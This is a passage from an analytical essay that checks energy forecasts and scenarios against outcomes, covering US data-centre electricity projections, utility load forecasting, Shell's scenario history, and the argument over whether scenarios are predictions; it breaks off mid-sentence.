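| 2007 | 2011 | About 32 TWh with the best technology, 107 TWh on current trends | About 68 TWh |
| 2016 | 2020 | 73 TWh on current trends | Very probably higher |
| 2024 | 2028 | 6.7% to 12% of US electricity | 4.4% in 2023 |

A Department of Energy fact sheet equates a 10% saving with 10.7 TWh, so the current-trends case for 2011 must have been about 107 TWh. The fact sheet gives the largest possible efficiency gain as 70%, which leaves 32 TWh. That agrees with Network Computing, which reported that the best technology would return use to its 2001 level. Berkeley Lab estimated that actual use was 70 TWh in 2014, only 4% more than in 2010.

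Actual use in 2011 was thus close to the middle of the range, and the current-trends case was more than 50% too high. This counts as a hit only if the efficient scenarios are included, since without them the report would have been wrong. Those scenarios described what would happen if the industry adopted better equipment, so they were partly goal-seeking. IT Jungle reported at the time that, on current trends, peak demand from the country's data centres would rise from 7 to 12 GW and require ten more power plants. If peak demand grew in proportion to electricity use, it rose by less than 1 GW, equivalent to between one and two of those plants.

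One reason for the slowdown was that companies moved their computing into very large data centres. Koomey, in *Surprise!: US data center electricity use has been growing slowly for years*, points out that nearly all the growth in server shipments after 2010 went to these "hyperscale" sites, which keep their servers busy. Ten servers that work 10% of the time do the same amount of computing as two that work 50% of the time, but the ten use a lot of electricity while idle.

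*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2016) appeared when electricity use had been flat for several years. Berkeley Lab (2016) said the number of servers would rise by 40% between 2010 and 2020 while electricity use hardly grew. For that to happen, the electricity used per server, including cooling, had to fall by a little over a fifth. CircleID (2016) lists five scenarios. Three explored better management, best practices and a faster shift to hyperscale sites, and another held efficiency at its 2010 level to show how much the industry had saved.

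Data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, according to Berkeley Lab figures cited in Boston 25 News' *How data center demand is reshaping electricity costs across the US*. That is roughly 175 TWh. The 2016 scenarios stop at 2020, so the 2023 figure doesn't test them directly. But use would have had to grow by 34% a year to get from the projected 73 TWh in 2020 to 175 TWh in 2023, so it was very probably already above the projection in 2020.

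The frozen-efficiency case was the only scenario high enough to cover the boom in data-centre demand. Berkeley Lab estimated the savings from efficiency at 620 TWh over the decade, and if they grew steadily from zero, that case reached about 200 TWh in 2020. But it was included as a counterfactual, and nobody presented it as a possible future. Counting it as a scenario puts the outcome inside the range, but a utility that read the report in 2016 would have had no reason to prepare for that much demand.

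The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) gave a considerably wider range than the same group's previous report. Its highest value for 2028, only four years ahead, is nearly twice its lowest. The wider range seems sensible after one projection that was much too high and another that was much too low.

Data centres worldwide now have a capacity of 120 GW, and the IEA's latest projection is that they will add another 120 GW by 2030, three-quarters of it for AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. The agency also tracks 93 large AI sites by satellite. Their capacity grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years and would be 50 GW once they are complete. Satellite images are a useful check on announcements because they show what companies have built, but they don't measure electricity use, and a data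 centre rarely draws its full capacity.

### Where the errors come from

A utility can forecast household demand from decades of data on weather, income and appliances. It has almost no such record for a gigawatt campus, a difficulty that Wilson and Meyer (2025), in *Forecasting for Large Loads*, mention along with the fast-changing technology. What it has is a list of requests for a grid connection. To turn one request into a forecast, it needs something like

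expected load = power requested × chance that the project is built here in time × share of the requested power it will use.

If a data centre requests 1,000 megawatts, has a 50% chance of being built and would use 70% of the power it requested, the expected load is 350 megawatts. A utility that enters the full 1,000 megawatts in its forecast overestimates the expected load by almost a factor of three.

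The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, explains in its summary of the Grid Strategies report that developers often ask several utilities about the same project to find the best deal. If a developer takes a 600-megawatt project to three utilities and each counts it in full, the project adds 1,800 megawatts to the national total. If each counts half, it adds 900 megawatts, which is still 50% too much, even though each utility has acted reasonably. Georgia Power's model allows for customers who choose another supplier, but it has no access to the other suppliers' lists.

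Some projects fail altogether. In late 2025, sixteen sites of at least a gigawatt each, nearly 30 GW in total, were due to open in 2026 or 2027, but only about half had begun construction.

Such errors would average out over a long list if the projects were independent. With 100 projects of 1 GW, each with a 60% chance of being built, the expected total is 60 GW and the standard deviation is about 5 GW. But if AI companies lose their financing, or turbines stay scarce, the chance drops for every project together. If nobody knows whether that shared chance is 40% or 80%, the total could be about 40 or about 80 GW, and adding more projects to the list doesn't narrow that gap. Wilson and colleagues likewise warn that utilities' assumptions about completion rates are correlated.

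Efficiency is uncertain too. If the amount of computing grows fivefold by 2030 and chips do three times as much work per kilowatt-hour, electricity use rises by 67%. If they do only twice as much, it rises by 150%. Cheaper computing also attracts more users, so the two numbers aren't independent of each other. (How much computing AI companies will want depends in turn on forecasts of AI itself.)

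Wilson and colleagues checked the utilities' forecast of 90 GW of data-centre growth against other estimates. TD Cowen had projected 65 GW from expected chip shipments, and a project tracker listed about 60 GW due before 2029. Wilson and colleagues concluded that the utilities' forecast was about 25 GW too high. Correcting it would reduce forecast total growth from 166 to 141 GW.

That correction may be out of date, because TD Cowen's estimate dates from May 2024, well before the forecasts it is supposed to correct. In July 2026, BloombergNEF used another chip-based model and got a total of about 118 GW for American data centres in 2030, according to *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW* (Walton, 2026). Comparing this total with the growth forecasts requires subtracting existing demand. The 175 TWh used in 2023 correspond to a peak of about 25 GW at a load factor of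 80%. If that peak had risen to 35 to 50 GW by 2025, the new model implies growth of 68 to 83 GW, which is closer to the utilities' figure than TD Cowen's estimate was.

Planners have started to ask for evidence that large projects will go ahead. PJM now counts a large customer in its near-term forecast only if there is a service agreement or a construction commitment. In September 2025, requests under review could have added as much as 27 GW to its forecast for 2030. In January 2026, PJM lowered its forecasts through at least 2032, including a 2.6% cut for the summer of 2028, which it attributed partly to the stricter checks. It also raised its average growth rate for the next ten years from 3.1% to 3.6%, so it has moved much of the growth to later years. Some utilities require large customers to pay for most of the capacity they reserve, whether they use it or not. In Indiana the minimum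 is 80%, which makes speculative requests expensive.

PJM buys generating capacity about three years ahead, in auctions where expected demand helps set the price, so customers can pay for a forecast long before anyone knows if it was right. Boston 25 News, in an article supplied by an energy seller, reports that the price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $270 for the following year, and reached a federally approved cap in the next three auctions. PJM's market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the cost of the last four auctions to data centres. Berkeley Lab's finding that forecast accuracy matters less than people think probably doesn't apply to a market like this one.

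### What can be judged by late 2026

In 2022, planners expected the summer peak to rise by 18 GW, from 804 to 822 GW, by 2025. Wilson and colleagues put the actual increase at 25 GW. Their figure for 2025 comes from that year's forecasts, not from meters, so a hot or cool summer could change the result somewhat. NERC's *Record Load Growth, High Temperatures Expected to Strain Grid This Summer* (2025) also indicates faster growth, with an expected peak 10 GW higher than a year earlier, more than double the previous year's increase.

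Reaching 166 GW in five years requires an average of 33 GW a year, over three times that increase. Annual electricity use is further behind the planners' forecasts. In November 2026 EIA put consumption at 4,216 TWh in 2025 and forecast 4,306 TWh for 2026 and 4,370 TWh for 2027, according to CNA. Those figures imply growth of 2.1% and then 1.5%, against the planners' 5.7% a year. If EIA is right about 2027, consumption would have to grow by 8.4% a year from 2027 to 2030 to end up 32% above its 2025 level. US consumption last grew that fast in the 1950s, when growth averaged 8.5% a year. Growth of 32% by 2030 already looks unlikely, even though 2% a year is much more than utilities saw in the 2010s.

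Berkeley Lab's range for 2028 looks more likely to contain the actual outcome. The range is 6.7% to 12% of total consumption, or roughly 300 to 530 TWh if consumption keeps growing at about EIA's rate. To fall within it, data centres would have to add between 25 and 70 TWh a year from 2023 on. EIA expects sales to commercial customers, which include most data centres, to rise by 54 TWh in 2026. That figure also covers offices and shops, so it is only a rough guide, but it is compatible with an outcome inside the range.

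The peak forecasts for 2030 can't be checked yet, and the outcome may be hard to interpret. *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth* (Wilden, 2026) reports that the consultancy Ascend Analytics expects more than 80% of the new large customers seeking a connection in Texas to have no matching generation by 2030. If demand then falls short of ERCOT's forecast of 139 GW, the forecasters may have overestimated how much power customers wanted, or customers may have wanted it and been unable to get it. Other customers will arrange their own supply. PacifiCorp, a utility in the West, already leaves new data centres out of its forecast because it expects them to do this, and about a third of the planned capacity that Wood Mackenzie tracks is at sites with their own generators. A data centre that runs on its own gas turbines adds to the country's electricity use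 but may add nothing to the peak that a utility has to meet.

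## Shell's scenarios

The oil company Shell has mostly published stories with a few numbers attached, so its scenarios are harder to check against outcomes than American utilities' numerical demand forecasts. They are still the best known scenarios in the energy business because of the widely repeated claim that they prepared the company for the 1973 oil crisis. The booklets from that time support only part of that claim. No independent researcher appears to have scored the later sets systematically, and too few numbers are on record to show whether outcomes fell inside their ranges.

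### How the work began

*Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson) dates Shell's first attempt to scan the distant future to 1967. *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022) starts in 1968, when the planner Ted Newland began working with Jimmy Davidson, the head of group planning. Michael Jefferson joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974 and worked on its scenarios for the next five years.

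The planners learned the method from the Hudson Institute, which Herman Kahn had founded in 1961. According to Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*, their joint work produced two main pictures of the world up to 2000, one a harmonious world of free trade and the other a "world of internal contradictions" with growing tensions and protectionism. Pierre Wack, a Frenchman with a gift for presentation, joined the team in 1971 and became its public face.

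Andersson argues that Shell also used scenarios to answer OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, and the Club of Rome, a group that warned of limits to growth. Both treated oil as a limited resource, and Shell responded by depicting a market full of innovation. If she is right, some of the scenarios were meant partly to persuade, which is a reason not to treat them as a neutral sample of possible futures.

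### What Shell expected before October 1973

In a history written for the fortieth anniversary of its scenarios, Shell says that Wack presented six scenarios in September 1972. They pointed to OPEC's growing power and to a possible Middle East crisis with a jump in the oil price. In October 1973 Arab producers imposed an embargo, and the price rose from about $2.50 a barrel to $11 within weeks. Shell says its managers were mentally prepared because they had already imagined such a crisis. It credits the scenarios with gains of billions of dollars from refineries that it sold or chose not to replace.

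Jefferson owns copies of the 1970s booklets, and the prices he quotes from them are much lower than $11. A January 1971 report gave prices no higher than $2.75 a barrel for 1975 and $3.50 for 1985. The January 1973 scenario book had three scenarios with sudden changes in the price and availability of oil before 1980, which suggests that it was the written version of Wack's river. The book's highest price was $6.15, in a scenario called Energy Crisis.

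The actual price was almost 80% above that. If the six scenarios and the outcome had been exchangeable draws, the outcome would have had a one-in-seven chance of ranking highest, so the miss is not very surprising. Price is the variable that made the scenarios famous, and they correctly included the possibility of a jump, but the actual jump was larger than any of them showed.

A 38-page paper from May 1973 was closer to the mood of the crisis. It presented a single scenario that threatened "the well-being and progress of the industrialised world", and urged governments to act. The paper called the scenario an extreme assumption.

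Shell's planners also underestimated the economic damage. Jefferson recalls that the crisis hurt growth and raised inflation more than Shell's operating companies had expected, and that the estimates circulating in January 1974 were still too optimistic. Many of his colleagues were too pessimistic about the exporting countries, which they expected to have serious trouble reinvesting their new income.

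The early scenarios also led to at least one bad investment. In one of the 1971 scenarios, coal and nuclear power supplied a much larger share of the world's energy, and Davidson later said that this work led directly to Shell's investments in both. In 1973 the company bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a design for a gas-cooled reactor. It left the venture in 1981, after concluding that no one could build the reactor at a profit. Any full estimate of what the scenarios earned Shell should subtract that loss from the gains on refineries.

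### The disagreement over 1979

According to the company's history, its scenarios helped it anticipate the second oil shock, which followed the Iranian revolution of 1979. Jefferson, however, says that when he had a hunch in March 1976 that the Shah would fall, only one colleague on the team, Hans DuMoulin, took it seriously. The June 1978 scenario book did mention a possible coup in Saudi Arabia or Iran. But Jefferson calls Wack and Newland "incorrigible optimists" who ignored the growing risks in the Middle East and prepared too late for the fall in oil prices in the 1980s.

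By then he had moved to Shell's European organisation, which issued a scenario called Hard Times in November 1979. In it the oil price rose sharply, fell, and then recovered modestly, much as it did over the next seven years. The central planning group published its own scenario of that name sixteen months later.

Jefferson is defending his own role, and the only evidence for his hunches is his memory. His quotations from the booklets are more reliable because he gives page numbers. Based on those quotations, Shell seems to have anticipated the second oil shock only in the weak sense that one booklet named Iran as one of two countries where a coup might happen. It is also hard to identify a single Shell view, because by his account the European office and the central planners expected different things.

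### Scoring the later sets

In January 1976, Shell's planners expected nuclear power to approach 50% of electricity generation by 1990, though they also included a "nuclear disappointment" case. Nuclear power has never come close to supplying half of the world's electricity. Shell's range may have contained the outcome, but Jefferson doesn't give a figure for the disappointment case. A year later, the planners correctly judged that solar panels would not have a major impact before the first few decades of the 21st century.

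The Shell archive includes three sets of global scenarios to 2020, published in 1993, 1996 and 1999. They deal mostly with politics and trade, which makes them hard to score on energy and emissions even though 2020 has passed. Jefferson found less than usual about energy in the 1996 set, and thought the public summary might have left out details from the original two volumes.

The energy scenarios to 2050 contain more numbers. Shell's *Energy Needs, Choices and Possibilities* (2001) has two storylines. In Dynamics as Usual, renewables expand quickly and then stall, while The Spirit of the Coming Age centers on hydrogen fuel cells. Shell (2008) replaced them with Scramble, in which governments compete for energy supplies and delay dealing with climate change, and Blueprints, in which coalitions of cities, companies and states act earlier. Shell's *Signals & Signposts* (2011) updated both scenarios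 after the financial crisis and added a single projection of primary energy for 2020 and 2030.

| Published | Statement | Where it appears | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | By 2020, solar and other renewables generate cheaper electricity than fossil fuels in many places | One of two scenarios | Broadly right |
| 1999 | The European Union ratifies the Kyoto climate treaty and the United States does not | One of two scenarios | Right |
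| 2001 | Wind and solar grow by about 20% a year for two decades, then stall | One of two scenarios | Solar grew faster and has not stalled |
| 2001 | New oil supplies cost less than $20 a barrel for at least ten years | Both scenarios | Probably far too low |
| 2008 | The coal industry doubles in size from 2000 to 2025 | One of two scenarios | Up 55% by 2010, with slower growth since |
| 2011 | Fossil fuels supply 80% of primary energy in 2020 | Single projection | Right |
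| 2011 | Energy emissions grow by about 2% a year over the coming decade | Single projection | Too high |
| 2011 | Solar energy rises from 6 exajoules (EJ) in 2020 to 20 EJ in 2030 | Single projection | Close in 2025 |

Shell's 2011 solar projection is probably the best result in the table. Interpolated at a steady growth rate, it gives about 11 EJ for 2025. Solar panels generated 2,723 terawatt-hours (TWh) that year, or 9.8 EJ, and Shell seems to have counted solar water heating as well. The panels that the IEA's 2010 outlook projected for 2024 would generate only about 0.7 EJ a year.

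Shell did less well on emissions, which it projected would grow 2% a year. Growth slowed after 2012, so this was too high even before the pandemic. Shell also projected that total energy use would grow slightly faster than 2% a year. *The Energy Security Scenarios* (Hone, 2023) confirms that the fossil share of energy stayed near 80%, so the slower growth in emissions suggests that total energy use was also below the projection.

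Shell's 2001 oil figure is a cost, not a price, so it can't be compared directly with market prices. But Shell expected low costs to hold down prices, and American refiners paid $101 a barrel for imported crude in 2012, or about $75 in 2000 dollars. Oil companies would hardly have passed up that much profit if new supplies had been plentiful at $20.

None of these rows can be used to test a range, because each number comes from one storyline, a single projection, or an assumption that both storylines share. Ethical Corporation's *Shell's future scenarios* reports one range from the 2008 set, with carbon dioxide emissions in 2050 of up to 40 billion tonnes in Scramble and roughly 25 to 35 billion in Blueprints. That range can't be checked until 2050. Shell's 2013 *New Lens Scenarios* quantifies its two storylines in tables, so a researcher could do more with it than with the older sets.

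### "Bracketed actual developments"

Shell has made one explicit claim that outcomes fell inside a scenario range. In September 2008 its planners began using two scenarios for the economic crisis, Severe-yet-Sharp and Deeper-and-Longer. In its 2011 booklet, Shell wrote that these "have, so far, bracketed actual developments".

"So far" covered less than two and a half years, and the booklet doesn't say which variable the claim refers to. Its chart of the scenarios compares trend growth rates after the recession, which nobody could have measured by February 2011. The comparison leaves out Shell's third scenario, Depression 2.0, which Shell considered unlikely. This makes the claim slightly stronger, because the outcome had to stay within the narrower range of the other two. The claim may well be true, but it comes from the team that wrote the scenarios, and outsiders have no numbers to check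 it against.

Jefferson makes a similar claim for the longer term, also without figures. Looking back at the scenario sets from 2008 on, he writes that key developments "have progressed within scenario ranges", with new technology near the fast end and policy near the slow end.

### Small sets and chosen successes

Shell's *Energy Needs, Choices and Possibilities* (2001) explains that two thought-provoking scenarios are more useful for the company's strategy than the wide range the IPCC had just produced. Two scenarios may suit a discussion among managers, but they leave a narrow range for the outcome to fall in. If the outcome and the scenarios were exchangeable random draws, the outcome would fall outside the range with probability 2/3 for two scenarios and 1/2 for three. The chance that five independent variables would all fall inside their two-scenario ranges would be 1 in 243. A run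 of misses would therefore be little evidence that the scenarios were poor, though a documented run of hits would be very impressive.

Shell's planners choose each pair of scenarios as opposites, which should give a wider range than a random pair would. In 2011 they described the pace of change as sluggish in Scramble and as the fastest they considered plausible in Blueprints. For a yes-or-no question, opposite scenarios can guarantee that one of them matches the outcome. The 1999 set had one scenario in which the Kyoto treaty worked and one in which the United States stayed out, so almost any outcome would have resembled one of them.

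Contrasting scenarios do not explore the uncertainty in an assumption they share. Both 2008 scenarios assumed that by 2015 the production of "easily accessible" oil and gas would no longer keep up with demand. Three years later Shell called the growth of North American shale gas one of the most important changes since it had published them. The assumption may be literally true, because shale gas is not easily accessible, but a reader who took it as a warning of scarce supplies would have been as badly prepared for that growth as the owners of the American import terminals.

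It is also sometimes unclear which scenarios should count towards the range. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) says that scenarios are not preferences, but in 2008 Shell's chief executive publicly preferred the outcomes of Blueprints, which makes that scenario closer to a goal-seeking one. Excluding Blueprints would leave only one scenario in the set, so there would be no range to compare outcomes with.

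Shell also replaces its scenarios often. It issued at least fourteen sets or major updates between 1993 and 2026, about one every two and a half years, although most of them look decades ahead. Few readers go back to a set that three newer ones have replaced. Frequent replacement also gives the company many storylines to choose from when it looks for successes. If thirty storylines each contained ten striking claims, and each claim had a 5% chance of coming true, Shell could expect to have about fifteen successes to cite.

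The anniversary history lists many successes, among them the collapse of the Soviet Union, concern about carbon dioxide and the Arab Spring of early 2011. For the Arab Spring, it credits *Signals & Signposts* with drawing attention to the impact of political tension in developing countries, and says that the booklet came out in late 2010. But the booklet is dated February 2011, after Tunisia's president had fled. Most of the text was probably written earlier, and it does say that the Middle East would feel the effects of inequality strongly, but it is hard to count this as a forecast of the Arab Spring.

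### The 2023 to 2026 editions

Recent editions include more numbers and separate exploratory scenarios from goal-seeking ones. The 2023 edition had one of each. In Archipelagos, the exploratory scenario, countries put their own security first, and the world warms by 2.2°C by 2100. Sky 2050 works backwards from the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Without Sky 2050, the edition has only one scenario and therefore no range.

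One solar figure in Shell's Archipelagos scenario already looks too low. In the scenario, the yearly increase in solar generation reaches about 400 TWh in the early 2030s, but the panels installed in 2025 alone can generate roughly 700 TWh a year. Shell's figure is a five-year average, so the comparison isn't exact, but the world will probably pass it several years early.

The 2025 edition took artificial intelligence (AI) as its theme, and Shell's *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026) continues it with three scenarios:

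- Archipelagos now has slower economic growth, more fossil fuel and less support for new low-carbon technology, because of unresolved conflicts and economic trouble.
- Surge assumes that AI transforms the economy. Data centres use much more electricity, but AI also improves power grids and makes it cheaper to remove carbon dioxide from the air.
- Horizon is the goal-seeking scenario, again built to limit warming to 1.5°C. Shell describes it as technically possible but not necessarily plausible.

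End-of-century warming in Shell's exploratory Archipelagos scenario has risen from 2.2°C to 2.5°C in three years. The new figure is at the upper limit given in the 2023 edition, in which Hone wrote that scenarios above 2.5°C "no longer appear plausible".

The two exploratory scenarios, Archipelagos and Surge, differ in several ways at once, so neither seems to describe a world where AI advances quickly while countries become more hostile to each other.

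On other questions the three scenarios hardly differ. In all of them, coal use peaks before 2030 and trade in liquefied natural gas grows to about 550 million tonnes a year by the end of the decade. If the world ships 480 or 620 million tonnes in 2030, the outcome will fall outside the range of all three. Carbon capture also grows from only around 11 million tonnes in 2024 to several billion tonnes a year in every scenario, even Archipelagos. Most British scenarios of the 2000s were too optimistic about carbon capture.

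Shell has published the data behind its 2026 scenarios, so outsiders will be able to check each variable's 2030 figure against the outcome.

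## Does a missed outcome count against scenarios that were never predictions?

When an outcome falls outside a published range, the scenario developers usually reply that they never predicted anything. Shell, for example, warns on its scenario pages that its scenarios are not projections or forecasts, that it designs them to make managers consider events that may be only remotely possible, and that investors should not rely on them. This defense is valid for some scenario sets and some kinds of miss, but for others it excuses a real failure. Whether it is valid depends mainly on what the developers offered the set for.

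### The case for disregarding misses

The argument that scenarios are not predictions dates back to the start of the method. Herman Kahn, whose institute taught Shell's planners to write scenarios, recalled in 1979 that he and his colleagues had chosen the word "scenario" to "deglamorize the concept". Roger Pielke Jr. quotes him in an article for AEI and also reports Kahn's view that some scenarios reflect the real world and others do not, and that nobody should assume in advance that a particular scenario does.

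Wack (1985) gives the fullest account of what scenarios are for in *Scenarios*, which he wrote for the Harvard Business Review after retiring from Shell. He argues that forecasts work while the world stays much the same but fail at major shifts, when managers need them most. He did not think better forecasting could solve this. Managers base their decisions on a mental model of their business, and he wanted scenarios to change that model. According to *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), he spent twelve years trying to write scenarios that would do so.

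Wack's method begins by separating what is uncertain from what is predetermined, meaning events that have already happened but whose consequences haven't yet appeared. For example, after heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, one can say that the water will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares a few days later. Shell's first set of four scenarios did little of this sorting. The scenarios covered a wide range of futures and each was internally consistent, but managers couldn't use them to make decisions. In his second article, Wack recalls telling a futurist that his six scenarios were beautifully written but "impenetrable".

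By Wack's standard, scenarios can be right about the future and still fail. Shell's scenarios of September 1972 included a disruption of oil supply, but he reports that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres acted on them, which he treats as a painful failure. His team had first aimed for scenarios it "would not be ashamed of" when it later compared them with reality, but it gave up that aim and concentrated on changing how managers saw the world. Harvard Business Review (2013) also describes Shell's kind of planning as never really about prediction.

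Craig and colleagues add an argument about what anyone can know. They take from two other researchers, Hodges and Dewar, four conditions that a situation must meet before a model of it can earn high confidence:

- People can observe it.
- Its structure stays constant over time.
- Its structure also stays constant when conditions outside the model vary.
- People can collect ample and accurate data about it.

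Satellite orbits meet all of these conditions, but the energy economy does not. Its structure changes, as it did after 1973, and it responds to laws, habits and inventions that modellers leave out. Craig and colleagues conclude that nobody can validate a long-range energy model in this sense.

They still find seven uses for such models, including training executives and checking that energy statistics add up, and they note that accurate prediction isn't one of the seven. Each use has its own measure of success, and most of the benefit goes to people who read a forecast when it is new. For example, the American Physical Society ran a study of energy efficiency in the summer of 1973 that it designed partly to draw physicists into the field, and no statistic for 2000 could show whether it succeeded in that.

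### Warnings that people act on

A forecast can also turn out wrong because people believed it and acted on it. Craig and colleagues consider this perhaps the most interesting way for a model to fail, since a warning is successful if it leads people to avoid the problem. Suppose the imaginary country's agency had warned in 2010 that demand would reach 130 TWh by 2025 and cause blackouts. If the government responded with strict efficiency standards and demand reached only 108 TWh, the projection would be 20% too high because the warning had worked.

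A forecaster who was simply wrong can also claim that the forecast led people to change course. That excuse holds only if the forecaster presented the projection as something to avoid and people acted because of it, on a large enough scale to explain the gap. The American forecasts for 2000 meet these conditions only in part. Craig and colleagues cite retrospective interviews which concluded that some of them influenced policy. But Dupree and West extended a trend they expected to continue, and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted demand to grow. Much of the later saving came from people responding to high oil prices, which would have risen without any forecast. The excuse would fit the IEA's solar projections only if governments had been so alarmed by the flat lines that they supported several times as many panels, which seems far-fetched.

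A forecast can also help bring about the outcome it predicts. The California Energy Commission correctly forecast in the 1970s that growth in electricity use would slow. Craig and colleagues report that its analysis eventually entered state and then federal law, which lowered demand and led to the cancellation of many planned power plants. If a warning that people heeded deserves credit even though the outcome it described didn't occur, a forecast that people acted on deserves slightly less credit for being accurate.

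The excuse is also weaker for a scenario set than for a single forecast, because a set can include one case in which readers ignore the warning and another in which they act on it. Similarly, three of the six scenarios in Shell's 1972 set began with the same disruption of oil supply but differed in whether private companies, governments, or nobody dealt with it.

### The case for counting them

Pedersen and colleagues write that emissions scenarios are not predictions, but also that negotiators and policymakers often use scenario ranges in UN climate talks. A negotiator who works between the lowest and highest scenarios is treating that span as the range of what can happen, despite such disclaimers.

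Scenario developers encourage readers to count missed outcomes against their scenarios by calling the scenarios plausible. Pedersen and colleagues say emissions scenarios should be plausible, and *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that explores plausible futures "without trying to predict the future". Calling a few futures plausible does not exclude all others, so one outcome outside the range does not refute the scenarios. But if outcomes keep falling outside it, the developers' sense of what was plausible was too narrow.

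In its disclaimer, Shell says that for Archipelagos, its exploratory scenario, it uses plausible assumptions to determine "what we believe will occur in the future". That is a forecast by any ordinary definition, yet Shell says in the same paragraph that its scenarios are not forecasts.

Wack made predictions too. He writes that by 1973 his team regarded the disruption as predetermined. They were sure that oil prices would rise rapidly during the decade, and uncertain only about the timing, the size of the increase and people's reactions. The team kept two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, only to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. Their confident prediction was correct, but if prices had stayed low through the 1980s, Shell's managers would have had good reason to count the error against him.

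A scenario set intended to prepare people can also fail to do so. To show how forecasts fail, Wack prints an oil company's 1978 range for world oil demand; the actual 1984 figure fell far outside it. If scenarios are supposed to handle such changes in demand better than forecasts do, a set in which every scenario omits the change has the same defect. Managers who planned for two outcomes and faced a third may be no better prepared than managers who had a wrong forecast, and they may be more confident.

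The validation argument doesn't answer this objection. It shows that nobody can establish in advance that a long-range model will be accurate, but the outcome is still informative afterwards. Craig and colleagues themselves use outcomes to conclude that forecasters underestimated uncertainty. If a model's errors can't be quantified, its users need a wider range, and it matters even more when the outcome falls outside a narrow one.

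Publishers who want their scenarios judged by how well they support decisions also need evidence that people use them that way. According to strategy+business, most companies that write scenarios find it difficult to base decisions on them. Chermack and colleagues summarize a study of 24 large Australian companies, most of which disclosed little about how their climate scenarios had informed strategy. Chermack and colleagues call the advantages of scenario planning proven, but they also say the method is somewhat hard to measure.

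### Whether scenarios need probabilities

Granger Morgan and David Keith argued in 2008 that detailed storylines without probabilities are likely to make people more overconfident. Every added detail makes a story less probable, because more things have to come true, but most people find a detailed story more believable. A storyline with five independent elements, each 70% likely, has about a 17% chance of coming true. Readers also find it harder to imagine other routes to the same result. Electricity demand might double because of data centres, electric heating or a hydrogen industry, but readers of a vivid story about data centres tend to overlook the other two. If Morgan and Keith are right, a disclaimer does little good, because the stories narrow readers' expectations even when they aren't meant as predictions.

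Chermack and colleagues cite research for the opposite effect, that scenarios help people overcome overconfidence and narrow thinking. Both claims could be true, because managers who spend weeks writing contrasting scenarios may see more possibilities, while people who read one or two finished stories may see fewer.

A scenario drawn as a single line has practically no chance of coming true exactly, so Morgan, in the lecture slides *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System*, attaches probabilities to ranges of outcomes. The imaginary agency, whose high case is 130 TWh, might give a 30% chance to demand above 125 TWh, 50% to demand between 115 and 125 TWh, and 20% to anything lower. A scorer could check the agency's calibration over many such statements. Morgan also recommends using agencies' past errors to set the width of new ranges, as Kaack and colleagues later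 did.

Many scenario planners refuse to give probabilities. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy* describes the Oxford approach, whose practitioners consider precise probabilities impossible in turbulent conditions and instead look for scenarios that a group finds plausible, challenging and useful. That is a fair reason to avoid false precision, but it doesn't rule out giving rough odds.

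Shell itself used rough odds in 1972 for a scenario in which the world found all the oil it needed. Its exploration staff estimated a 30% chance of finding enough in each oil province, so the chance of finding enough in three provinces would be about 3% if the results were independent. The scenario also needed two other unlikely developments, so the planners called it "three miracles" and used it to show managers how much their existing plans took for granted. Because it widened the range of the set, a scorer who counts it gives Shell credit for a future that its planners told managers not to expect.

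### A test based on purpose

The fairest test of a scenario set is whether it served the purpose its authors stated when they published it. A purpose supplied later makes for a much weaker test, because almost any set turns out to have been useful for something.

| What the authors offer | What counts against the set | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| A range that should contain the outcome | Outcomes outside it more often than chance allows, or mostly on one side | One narrow miss, or a miss over a few years |
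| A few contrasting futures | A development that mattered to readers' decisions and that every scenario left out | A number beyond the highest or lowest scenario, if the set included that kind of change |
| A route to a goal | The route fails although governments follow it, or the world overtakes it without trying | A shortfall when nobody pursued the goal |
| A model run under fixed policy | The error that remains after allowing for changes in policy | The error that those changes explain |

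The SRES emissions scenarios belong in the first row because the IPCC offered them as generally covering the full range. Global emissions stayed within the scenario range, but emissions outside the OECD did not. During the boom, Leggett and Logan (2008) warned in *Are Carbon Dioxide Emissions Rising More Rapidly Than Expected?* that short-term comparisons with IPCC scenarios "miss the mark", and the later slowdown supports their warning.

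The importance of a miss also depends on the decision being made. Morgan advises starting from the decision and asking whether a different prediction would change it. For someone choosing which kind of power plant to build, a 50% cost error may not matter if the alternative would still be more expensive.

Shell's scenario sets mostly offer contrasting futures. If they are judged by how well they prepared readers, the low oil prices in the January 1973 book were a minor miss, because managers who prepared for the price jumps it did show were better off than those who did not. The two 2008 scenarios had a more serious miss, because they did not prepare readers for shale gas.

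Contrasting scenarios can also succeed before any outcome is known. In 2006 the leaders of NASA's Johnson Space Center rejected three scenarios from an internal team, and many of the leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. According to Chermack and colleagues' summary, the discussion nevertheless led the centre to form partnerships with industry and appoint a chief technologist.

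The IEA's goal-seeking scenarios are the obvious example of routes to a goal. AEI shows that nuclear generation has been below all of them since 2010 and that total energy demand kept rising past the point where they had it level off. We can't infer much about the modelling from either result, because governments did not adopt the policies in the scenarios. Solar does count against the scenarios, because it exceeded them without the effort they assumed.

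President Nixon's Project Independence is a less common case because the government adopted the goal. In 1973 he announced a plan to end oil imports by 1980, with a graph that Craig and colleagues say had little or no analytical basis. Imports were higher in 1980 than in 1973, which counts against the plan, though a defender could dispute how much of it the government carried out.

### When the condition fails

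A run under fixed policy is a conditional statement, such as "if the law stays as it is, the country will use 120 TWh". When the law changes, the outcome no longer tests the statement directly. The law nearly always changes over long horizons. If the chance of a major new energy law is 10% each year, the chance of twenty years without one is 12%. A publisher could therefore avoid almost every check on its long-range projections by pointing to a new law.

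A scorer can get around this by putting the actual policies into the original model and running it again. The total error then splits into two parts:

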